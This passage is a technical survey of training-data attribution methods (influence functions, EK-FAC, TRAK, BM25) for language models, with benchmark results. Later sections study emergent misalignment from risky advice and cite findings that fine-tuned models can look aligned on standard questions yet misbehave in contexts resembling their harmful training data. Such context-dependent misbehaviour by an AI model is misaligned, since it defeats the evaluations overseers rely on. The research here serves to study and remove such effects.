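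DataInf is also a rough approximation. It inverts a separate curvature matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, instead of averaging the matrices first. *HyperINF* (2024) warns that this risks a large error in large models. DataInf's results often differed from the plain gradient product's, for example 39% against 14% on sentence transformations. If the damped inverse had been a multiple of the identity, an accurate solver would have given the same ranking as the gradient product. The claims that DataInf is accurate and that curvature hardly matters therefore can't both be true.

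There is direct evidence that more accurate curvature improves influence scores, but only from small models. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and computed influence with increasingly accurate versions of the curvature. The more accurate versions consistently gave better scores. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC misestimating the amount of curvature along its directions, an error that its successor, EK-FAC, corrects.

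### A different question: the proximal Bregman response function

The second explanation, uncertain convergence, is closer to an earlier argument by Bae and colleagues that, for networks that have not converged, influence functions measure something other than the effect of retraining. Li and colleagues saved the model at several points during fine-tuning and found that the influence methods stayed inaccurate and unstable, while representation similarity remained accurate. The parameters also kept changing after the losses had leveled off.

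Most of the mismatch comes from retraining from scratch (the warm-start gap), damping (the proximity gap) and longer training (the non-convergence gap). Bae and colleagues call these gaps because they are differences between the questions being asked. The calculation itself introduces linearization error, from replacing a curved response with a straight line, and solver error, from inverting the curvature only approximately, as LiSSA does when it stops early.

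The proximal Bregman response function, which describes the nudged network from earlier, leaves out all three gaps. Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters and $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's output on training example $i$. Reducing the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

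Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one:

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

For half the squared error, it simplifies to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. The network's existing predictions take the place of the training labels, so the objective doesn't reward fitting the other examples better than the network already does. The middle term rewards a worse fit to $z$, and the last term is the damping.

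At $\epsilon = 0$ the trained network exactly minimizes this objective, even if it was far from a minimum of the original loss. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for this objective, rather than an approximation to the usual influence. Predicting the effect of a full deletion still requires linear extrapolation from $\epsilon = 0$ to $1/N$.

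Bae and colleagues tested this on several networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the trained network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
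| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, each correlation is imprecise, and training noise probably lowered the correlations with retraining. Still, the correlations in the last column are much higher for every network.

Some of the apparent failure of influence functions was due to a missing control run. In a further experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same network, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference, which cancels much of the effect of longer training. The Pearson correlation with influence rose from 0.21 to 0.73 for a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on a dataset of building energy use.

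There is less evidence for language models. Bae and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on newspaper text and measured each part of the mismatch as an average distance between outputs. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were 58, 31 and 62, compared with 5.0 for linearization and 3.3 for the solver. The linearization and solver errors were again smaller than the gaps, but in the image classifiers they had been below 0.1. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 steps on this transformer. Li and colleagues ran it for ten steps on a model with seven billion parameters, so their solver error could be much larger, and their LiSSA scores may not have approximated even the proximal Bregman response.

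Exact scores might not have found the harmful examples either. The proximal Bregman objective penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the whole training set, including the other 19 harmful examples. Removing one harmful example under this objective therefore gives a model that fits that answer less well but keeps giving the others, and such a model is almost certain to be about as compliant as before. Deleting all 20 examples and retraining from the original Llama 2 removes that constraint. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearization error and the warm-start gap grew as they removed more data, so adding up 20 small scores may greatly understate the group's effect. This could be checked directly with Li and colleagues' benign and mixed models, by comparing the sum of the 20 scores for the log-probability of a refusal with the actual difference between the two models.

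## Facts and grammar with a known source in the training data

In most of their tests on Llama 2, Li and colleagues had to assume which training examples were responsible for an answer. The assumption is much safer for an invented fact, because a model can only learn it from the documents that state it. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark on this idea. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available four-billion-parameter language model, on made-up functions and rules. Then they checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught each one.

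### Invented functions and rules

In the function task, each function the model learns has a new name, which the researchers added to the model's vocabulary, and returns the same new answer token for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of about 140 words that explain each function in styles ranging from a tutorial to a test file. The researchers query the model for the function's output for an input number and in a phrasing that appear in none of the documents.

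In the routing task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it doesn't, whatever its other properties.

If each fact has $N$ documents, recall is the share of them that appear in an attribution method's top $N$. The table shows recall on the function task with 50 functions, where a random ranking would score 0.02. BM25 is a search formula that only matches words, giving rare words more weight.

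| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with a wider projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Much of TRAK's drop in recall comes from its random projection, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers in the standard version. Increasing this to about 127,000 numbers raised recall at 50 documents per fact from 0.07 to 0.51.

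The rest of the decline is harder to interpret, because the model also saw each document fewer times as the number of documents grew. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when a fact had one document but only 4 times when it had 50. The low scores may also be partly correct, since deleting any one of 50 documents about a fact would probably change almost nothing, as with the duplicated points in the regression.

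Representation similarity had an average recall of only 0.10 here, though it was nearly perfect in most of Li and colleagues' tests, where the responsible examples looked like the query. The researchers here made sure that the responsible examples did not resemble the query.

In a harder version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added a one-line distractor for every document that used the query's exact phrasing but was about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to zero and EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06. On the routing task, no gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32 at any number of documents, while BM25 again found every relevant document.

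### Why a well-learned token gets a small score

Yu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the loss. A language model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

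$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

The probabilities of all the wrong tokens add up to $1-p_y$, so every derivative approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the right token. The negative log-odds loss, $-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, behaves differently:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{odds}}}{\partial z_y} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{odds}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y} \quad (i \neq y).$$

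Each of these is the cross-entropy derivative divided by $1-p_y$. The chain rule carries both sets of derivatives back to the parameters in the same way, so

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{odds}}.$$

When the model has learned a fact thoroughly, cross-entropy produces almost no gradient on the token that states it, whereas the log-odds loss always produces a gradient at the logits with a length between 1 and $\sqrt 2$.

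Further training on a token that the model already predicts well would change little, so the small gradient is not a mistake in the influence function. But the model may predict the token well only because it was trained on the document in question. The point at $x = 30$ in the regression had the same problem.

A document's score is normally an average over its tokens, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a document has 240 tokens and five of them state the answer. The model gives these five a probability of 0.99, and each would score 10 with the log-odds loss. The other 235 have a probability of 0.5 and log-odds scores that vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With log-odds, the answer tokens add 50 to the document's total, and the other tokens add noise with a standard deviation of about 15. With cross-entropy, the answer tokens add only 0.5, and the noise has a standard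 deviation of about 8. The document's rank under cross-entropy therefore depends almost entirely on tokens unrelated to the answer, which Yu and colleagues call dilution.

They tried two fixes: computing the training documents' gradients with the log-odds loss, and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows recall, averaged over the numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
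|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Gradient product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | Gradient product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

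On the plain function task, changing the loss is enough. The top ten tokens matter mainly when there are distractors, largely because the documents differ in length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging divides the real document's total by a number 20 times as large. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the gradient product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. If training gives every token equal weight, the sum also better matches deleting a document, which removes all of its tokens.

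TRAK has a further problem with distractors because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had memorized, and almost 0.2 for the distractors. As a result, TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

However, ranking a distractor highly may sometimes be correct, even though the benchmark counts distractors as irrelevant. Each one ends in the same answer token as the function it accompanies, so it could make that answer more likely in the query's phrasing. Models trained with distractors were also less accurate than those trained without them, which suggests that the distractors affected the answers.

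Both repairs make the scores better for finding documents but harder to interpret as effect sizes. A log-odds score is no longer the derivative of the output with respect to a document's weight in training, and an average over ten selected tokens leaves out most of what a deletion removes, so neither directly predicts how much the output will change.

### Deleting the documents and retraining

The repairs also helped to find documents whose removal changes a model's answers. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned in the process. They then removed 11,522 highly ranked examples, less than 1% of the data, and retrained with eight seeds. According to the benchmark's annotations, the same number of examples state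 at least one of the 50 facts.

Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, because models lose some facts when only the seed changes. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was after the removals. All tokens count toward these scores.

| Examples removed | Drop with the original score | Drop with log-odds | Share of fact-stating examples removed |
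|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choice | 8 | 40 | 24% with log-odds |
| EK-FAC's choice | 30 | 44 | 27% with log-odds |
| Gradient product's choice | 7 | 22 | 17% with log-odds |
| BM25's choice | 15 | n/a | 76% |
| All annotated examples | 9 | n/a | 100% |

TRAK's drop became 4.9 times as large. For EK-FAC and the gradient product, using only the top ten tokens increased the drop by one or two points with log-odds and by four or five points with the original score.

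Removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, with a standard error of 3. The drop may be small because the annotations miss some sources, or because the model can guess many answers from the general pattern of a relation, such as which languages people from a country usually speak. The log-odds rankings included examples that teach such patterns, and removing them lowered accuracy on other facts of the same relations by 8 to 15 points. Removing the annotated examples lowered accuracy on those other facts by only about 1 point. Accuracy on facts about other relations hardly changed in either case.

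The examples a human would pick as the source of a fact can therefore be a poor choice for deletion. Deleting examples chosen using the log-odds scores has a much larger effect, but doing so to make a model forget one fact would also damage its knowledge of similar facts.

### Training with and without the source

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish the source before they looked at any scores. They trained small language models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and freely licensed text. For each property of interest, such as a grammatical form or a fact, they took three steps:

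1. Remove the sentences with the property from the training data.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on what is left. Keep only test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for these items and check how many of the top ten have the property.

The test items for grammar are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, for example "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model gets an item right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The score for a training sentence $z$ is the difference between its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ and on the incorrect one $s^-$:

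$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-).$$

A training sentence about injured boys raises the probability of both sentences, and the subtraction cancels most of this effect. A training sentence that uses "himself" correctly should raise the probability of only the first.

The researchers tested reflexive pronouns and three other grammatical forms:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars");
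- negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which need a negation or a similar context ("I'm not playing anymore");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?").

The table shows accuracy in percent for the full model, followed by accuracy for the filtered model. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Grammatical form | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
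|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 58.1 → 61.7 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.0 → 18.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| Question word order | 21.8 → 12.6 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

In the larger training runs, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on most forms to about chance or below, but the models kept most of their ability with quantifiers after "there". The filter caught only 78% of the sentences with this form in a hand-checked sample, and the rest may have been enough for the models to learn it. For reflexives, the smallest model did slightly better without the relevant sentences, so it had probably learned little from them.

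Models also often learned facts even after the sentences stating them were removed from the training data. To remove a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities and, if an entity was rare enough, all other mentions of it. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia knew 659 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text. A model trained on the filtered text still knew 398 of those 659 facts, or 60%.

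The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" from the data can help a model choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic by removing a competing answer. Some of the changes are probably noise, since each model was trained only once and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders.

The same noise affects the choice of test items in the second step. At 5.6 billion tokens, 354 reflexive items went from right to wrong after removal, and 103 went from wrong to right. Chance probably explains some of the 354 as well. For quantifiers, the numbers were 69 and 1, so nearly all of those changes seem to be real.

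### What the top-ranked sentences contain

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods, all of which use cosines as scores. The simplest uses gradients without curvature, and the second is K-FAC. The third is TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It estimates curvature from the gradients of both the training examples and the queries. The table shows the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the removed form, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

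| Grammatical form | Plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was best for all four grammatical forms. TrackStar was best for facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences contained both entities in the fact. For the Wikipedia model, the figure was 26%.

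A high percentage does not mean that removal has a large effect. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by only 7 points for quantifiers, which had the highest percentages, but by 25 points for reflexives, which had the lowest. Quantifiers after "there" are fairly common in ordinary text, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. The percentage for reflexives was higher in models trained on less text, even though the smallest model did not need the reflexive sentences.

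The percentages may also understate how good the rankings are. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were grammatically related to the query. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove these related sentences and retrain, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

BM25 found reflexives perfectly because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so the subtraction leaves only the pronoun to search for. On the other forms, BM25 did no better than the best attribution method.

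The subtraction was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, where influence on the correct sentence alone gave much worse rankings. It made little difference for the other forms and for facts. Someone investigating a refusal could also subtract the influence on a compliant answer, but the two responses differ in almost every word, so the subtraction would cancel much less.

### Gradient length and normalization

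About 22% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for facts in the Wikipedia model were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalization, their rescaling of every gradient to length one, although normalization also solves a problem.

Write $g$ for the gradient of a training example, $q$ for the gradient of the measured output, and $\hat g = H^{-1/2}g$ and $\hat q = H^{-1/2}q$ for the same gradients after adjustment for curvature. Apart from its sign, the influence score is

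$$q^\top H^{-1} g = \|\hat q\|\,\|\hat g\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the adjusted gradients. The length $\|\hat q\|$ is the same for all training examples, but $\|\hat g\|$ can vary a lot. A long document or one that the model predicts badly often has a long gradient, which can put it near the top for many unrelated queries.

Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of C4, a large collection of web text, for the sources of facts that a model with eight billion parameters had learned. Without normalization, long, irrelevant passages often ranked at the top, and a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of queries. Normalization raised this to 39.3%, and adding TrackStar's curvature correction raised it to 51.5%.

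Chang and colleagues point out that normalized scores correspond to a form of relative influence, which Barshan and colleagues proposed in *RelatIF* (2020). Relative influence ranks examples by how much they can change one output for a given change in the model's overall loss.

To see why this gives a cosine, add weight $\epsilon$ to a training example. Near a minimum, this raises the average training loss by about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|\hat g\|^2$. If every example may raise the loss by the same small amount $b$, its weight has to be $\epsilon = \sqrt{2b}/\|\hat g\|$. The size of the resulting change in the output is then

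$$\epsilon\,|q^\top H^{-1}g| = \sqrt{2b}\;\|\hat q\|\,|\cos\varphi|.$$

The length of the training gradient cancels out because an example with a longer gradient disturbs everything else more and so gets a smaller weight.

A real deletion removes one copy of each example, whatever the length of its gradient. Suppose example A has an adjusted gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query, and example B has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8. Normalization ranks B far above A because it compares only the cosines. But the predicted effect of deleting each example is proportional to its length times its cosine, which is 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B.

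Fragments get higher scores for a similar reason. The city's name accounts for much more of the gradient in "Buenos Aires, October 23." than in a 40-word sentence. After normalization, the fragment's gradient aligns more closely with the query's, even if the name has an equal effect on the model in both.

The short distractors in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark may have caused the same problem. TrackStar's recall there was only 0.13 even with both repairs, while the gradient product and EK-FAC reached at least 0.99. Yu and colleagues suspect that normalization gives short documents too much weight, but have not tested this.

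Researchers who normalize gradients could still estimate the effect of deleting a document if they stored each gradient's original length, which takes only one extra number per document.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Even with normalization, attribution methods are often worse than a simple word search at finding text that states a fact. In the C4 search, BM25 found such a passage in its top ten for 84.5% of queries, and TrackStar did for 51.5%. But when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average and BM25's by 0.83. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than the sentences TrackStar retrieved (0.52 against 0.90).

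These results are consistent with the FTRACE-TREX retraining test, in which deleting every annotated example had a small effect. They are weaker evidence about deletion, though, because a passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little further effect on it at the end.

The factor $1-p$ could also explain a pattern in TrackStar's rankings. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. The share was lower for the most common facts, even though the data contains many more passages about them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns common facts early and that their gradients are small by the end of training. Ambiguous questions in the benchmark may also contribute.

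Supporting text remains hard to find with larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found fact-supporting documents in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. They searched a sample of the pretraining data, which may not have included some of the missing documents. The retraining results also show that a document can affect the answer without stating the fact.

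Word search, such as BM25, has an advantage in these tests because the query and the supporting text usually share names. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removes this advantage by consistently replacing entities in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The model then learns a false fact that BM25 cannot easily trace. On Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 contained 31% of the relevant examples, compared with 63% for the cosine between gradients and 23% for the unnormalized gradient product. On the smaller Pythia-1b, normalization made little difference (49% against 47%).

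Jiao and colleagues also removed top-ranked examples and retrained the model. They report that removing the examples chosen by attribution methods changed the model's factual predictions the most. This is better evidence of influence than the retrieval results, because it does not depend on which examples a person would consider relevant.

They ran a similar test with fewer than 100 unsafe examples mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations. Removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-based method, and retraining made the model safer. But LESS became much worse at detecting unsafe examples when the harmless data included refusals of harmful requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, its score for Llama 3.1 fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while Wildguard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). LESS and the other attribution methods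 often ranked the refusals among the most unsafe examples, probably because the two are similar in style. Deleting everything near the top of such a ranking would also remove examples that teach the model to refuse.

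## OLMo 3: removing the top-ranked documents

In the tests on invented facts and harmful examples, researchers had usually planted the source themselves. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, nobody knows in advance which documents make a model cautious, politically liberal or quick to use bold text. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published results on this harder case. They used OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers release the training data as well as the parameters.

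### Seven behaviors

Rosser and Lee started from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had finished pretraining and mid-training. Mid-training is a second stage of 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official SFT data that kept its mix of categories.

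They looked for differences between the models before and after SFT and chose seven behaviors: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese Communist Party, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests. For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

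Four methods ranked the documents:

- EK-FAC estimated each document's influence on a set of target queries.
- The activation method compared how SFT had shifted the model's internal activations on a document with how it had shifted them on questions that bring out the behavior.
- A probe, which is a linear classifier on the activations, scored documents after training on synthetic responses with and without the behavior.
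- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each document and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents and, in a second round, the top 25%. They retrained from the same mid-trained model and compared the results with those from removing the same number of documents at random.

Refusal was the only behavior that the targeted removals clearly reduced. For the others, removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% helped little. Removing the documents the probe ranked highest did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly, and the model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviors too.

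For both-sides framing, they also removed more and more documents in the order of the judge's ranking. The behavior declined, but just as fast as when they removed documents at random. Without that random baseline, the ranking would have looked successful. The behavior declines either way because a model with less SFT is a worse assistant overall, and its assistant-like habits weaken.

The most surprising case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing the top 10% deletes 2,500 documents, enough to include all 50, yet the retrained models used the phrase as often as before. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 each method removed. The judge could have missed some because it was prompted to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical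 agreement. A more direct test would be to delete the 300 or so documents that contain the word "feeling" and retrain.

Rosser and Lee also stripped the bold markers from training documents, but the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

Training the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced six of the seven behaviors, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase at all. The model began to refuse again when the coding data also included the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. It refused more than the model trained on the full set without its top 10%. Since both removing and adding these documents changed how often the model refused, the rankings for refusal must have found documents that affect it.

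### The misalignment control

The methods may have failed because they do not work at all. To check this, Rosser and Lee used emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the financial advice had the strongest effect of any dataset in the original experiments.

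The fine-tuned model answered eight questions 100 times each, and GPT-4o graded 18.72% of the answers as misaligned. Each method was then used to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to remove.

| Removal method | Finance documents removed | Benign documents removed | Finance share of what is left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 50% | 13.94% |
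| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 24% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 3% | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work in the control, so their failures on the seven OLMo behaviors are informative about whether those behaviors have identifiable sources. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in the control, so its failure on the seven behaviors is little evidence either way.

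The control is also a much easier problem, because any reader can recognize bad financial advice and the methods could delete half of the data instead of 10% or 25%. Finding 97% of the bad advice shows that a judge can detect bad advice, but not that it can find the documents that make a model present both sides of a question.

The 0% comes from eight general questions, which might not reveal what the model learned from the 163 finance documents that remained after the judge's removals. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and benign data can look well aligned on standard questions and still misbehave in contexts that resemble the harmful data.

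### Why EK-FAC had less effect

EK-FAC removed 191 more finance documents than the activation method, but the resulting model gave about twice as many misaligned answers. Rosser and Lee note this but don't explain it.

Some harmful documents may do more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the official SFT version of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that share. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

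They also trained a model on half bad and half good advice. WildGuard, the safety classifier from the DATE-LM tests, scored 0.9998 out of 1 at telling the two apart, and EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. The number of harmful documents a method removes is therefore a poor guide to its effect. In Rosser and Lee's control, the activation method may have removed the more potent finance documents.

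If so, it is odd that EK-FAC found potent documents for Paulo and colleagues but not for Rosser and Lee. One reason could be that they measured influence on different outputs. Like Quirke and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues used a loss based on a judge's ratings of many sampled answers. They weighted each answer by how far its rating was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers then count with opposite signs, which cancels what they have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. An influence score for misaligned answers alone would also be high for documents that teach a model to give advice of any kind. Rosser and Lee do not describe their target queries in enough detail to tell whether they used such a score, but it would be consistent with EK-FAC ranking 1,751 ordinary conversations in the top half.

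The 6-point difference between EK-FAC and the activation method could also be due to chance. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling answers, which is too small to explain it. But Rosser and Lee report only one run per method, so the variation between seeds is unknown. If the rate has a standard deviation of 2 points or more between seeds, the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

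The random removal suggests that the noise could be this large. The rate fell by almost 5 points even though the finance share stayed at 50%, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. The fall may be due to training on half as many documents or to variation between the two runs.

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points requires about 11 models per method, based on the formula used earlier for single deletions and a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter. Detecting EK-FAC's 1.8-point lead over random removal with the same probability would require about 130 models per method.

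More seeds would show whether the difference is real but not what causes it. To find the cause, one could remove the top 4,000 finance documents in each ranking and no benign ones. Every training set would then contain 2,000 finance documents, so any remaining difference would be due to which finance documents were left.

Filtering by score can have a large effect on misalignment. *TAME* (2026) scores individual tokens and masks the highest-scoring ones out of the training signal. Masking the top 40% cut the misalignment rate of a Llama model from 8.6% to 0.4%, while masking a random 40% lowered it only to 8.0%. For a Qwen model, the rate fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and random masking did not lower it.

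### Diffuse support and elicitation

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviors they could not remove. The first is diffuse support, where SFT teaches the behavior but thousands of documents each contribute a little. The second is elicitation, where the model learned the behavior before SFT as part of an assistant persona that almost any SFT data brings out.

Both explanations predict that ranked removal will fail, because any large enough part of the data is sufficient. As an illustration, suppose that after training on $n$ documents a model shows a behavior in a share

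$$r(n) = 90\%\times\left(1-e^{-n/2000}\right)$$

of its answers, whichever documents they are. With all 25,000 documents, the rate is almost exactly 90%. Removing a quarter of them lowers it by less than 0.01 percentage points. To halve the rate, one would have to delete about 94% of the data. Every document's true leave-one-out effect is practically zero, so even a perfectly accurate attribution method would have nothing to rank.

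The explanations make different predictions about the model before SFT. If SFT only elicits a behavior, the mid-trained model should already show it whenever it acts as an assistant. This is hard to check because the mid-trained model often lost track of the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with the word "Okay", and separately looked only at usable answers. Both steps brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on every behavior and closed the gap entirely on some. A sizable gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the weakest behaviors after training on code alone.

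In another test, Rosser and Lee took responses by the official SFT model, cut them off just before a behavior appeared, and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviors on its own. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which they conclude SFT did teach.

Elicitation is thus a good explanation for both-sides framing and the liberal lean, but it does not explain why filtering failed for validating feelings. Support for that behavior may be spread across many documents, such as thousands of polite and sympathetic responses. Or the methods may have ranked the wrong documents highest, which the published results cannot rule out.

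### Objections to the OLMo result

The SFT data overlaps with OLMo's mid-training mix because both include Tülu 3, an older instruction dataset. Deleting a document from the SFT set may therefore leave a copy, or something very similar, in the mid-training data. As a result, this experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it had never seen the deleted data.

To address the objection, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the work using a version of OLMo from before mid-training, testing both-sides framing and validating feelings. This model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially when they removed the top-ranked 10% of documents for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data produced weaker versions of the behaviors. Some of the apparent success may not be real, because models with lower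 behavior scores were often also worse assistants. But the result suggests that mid-training accounts for part of the original failure.

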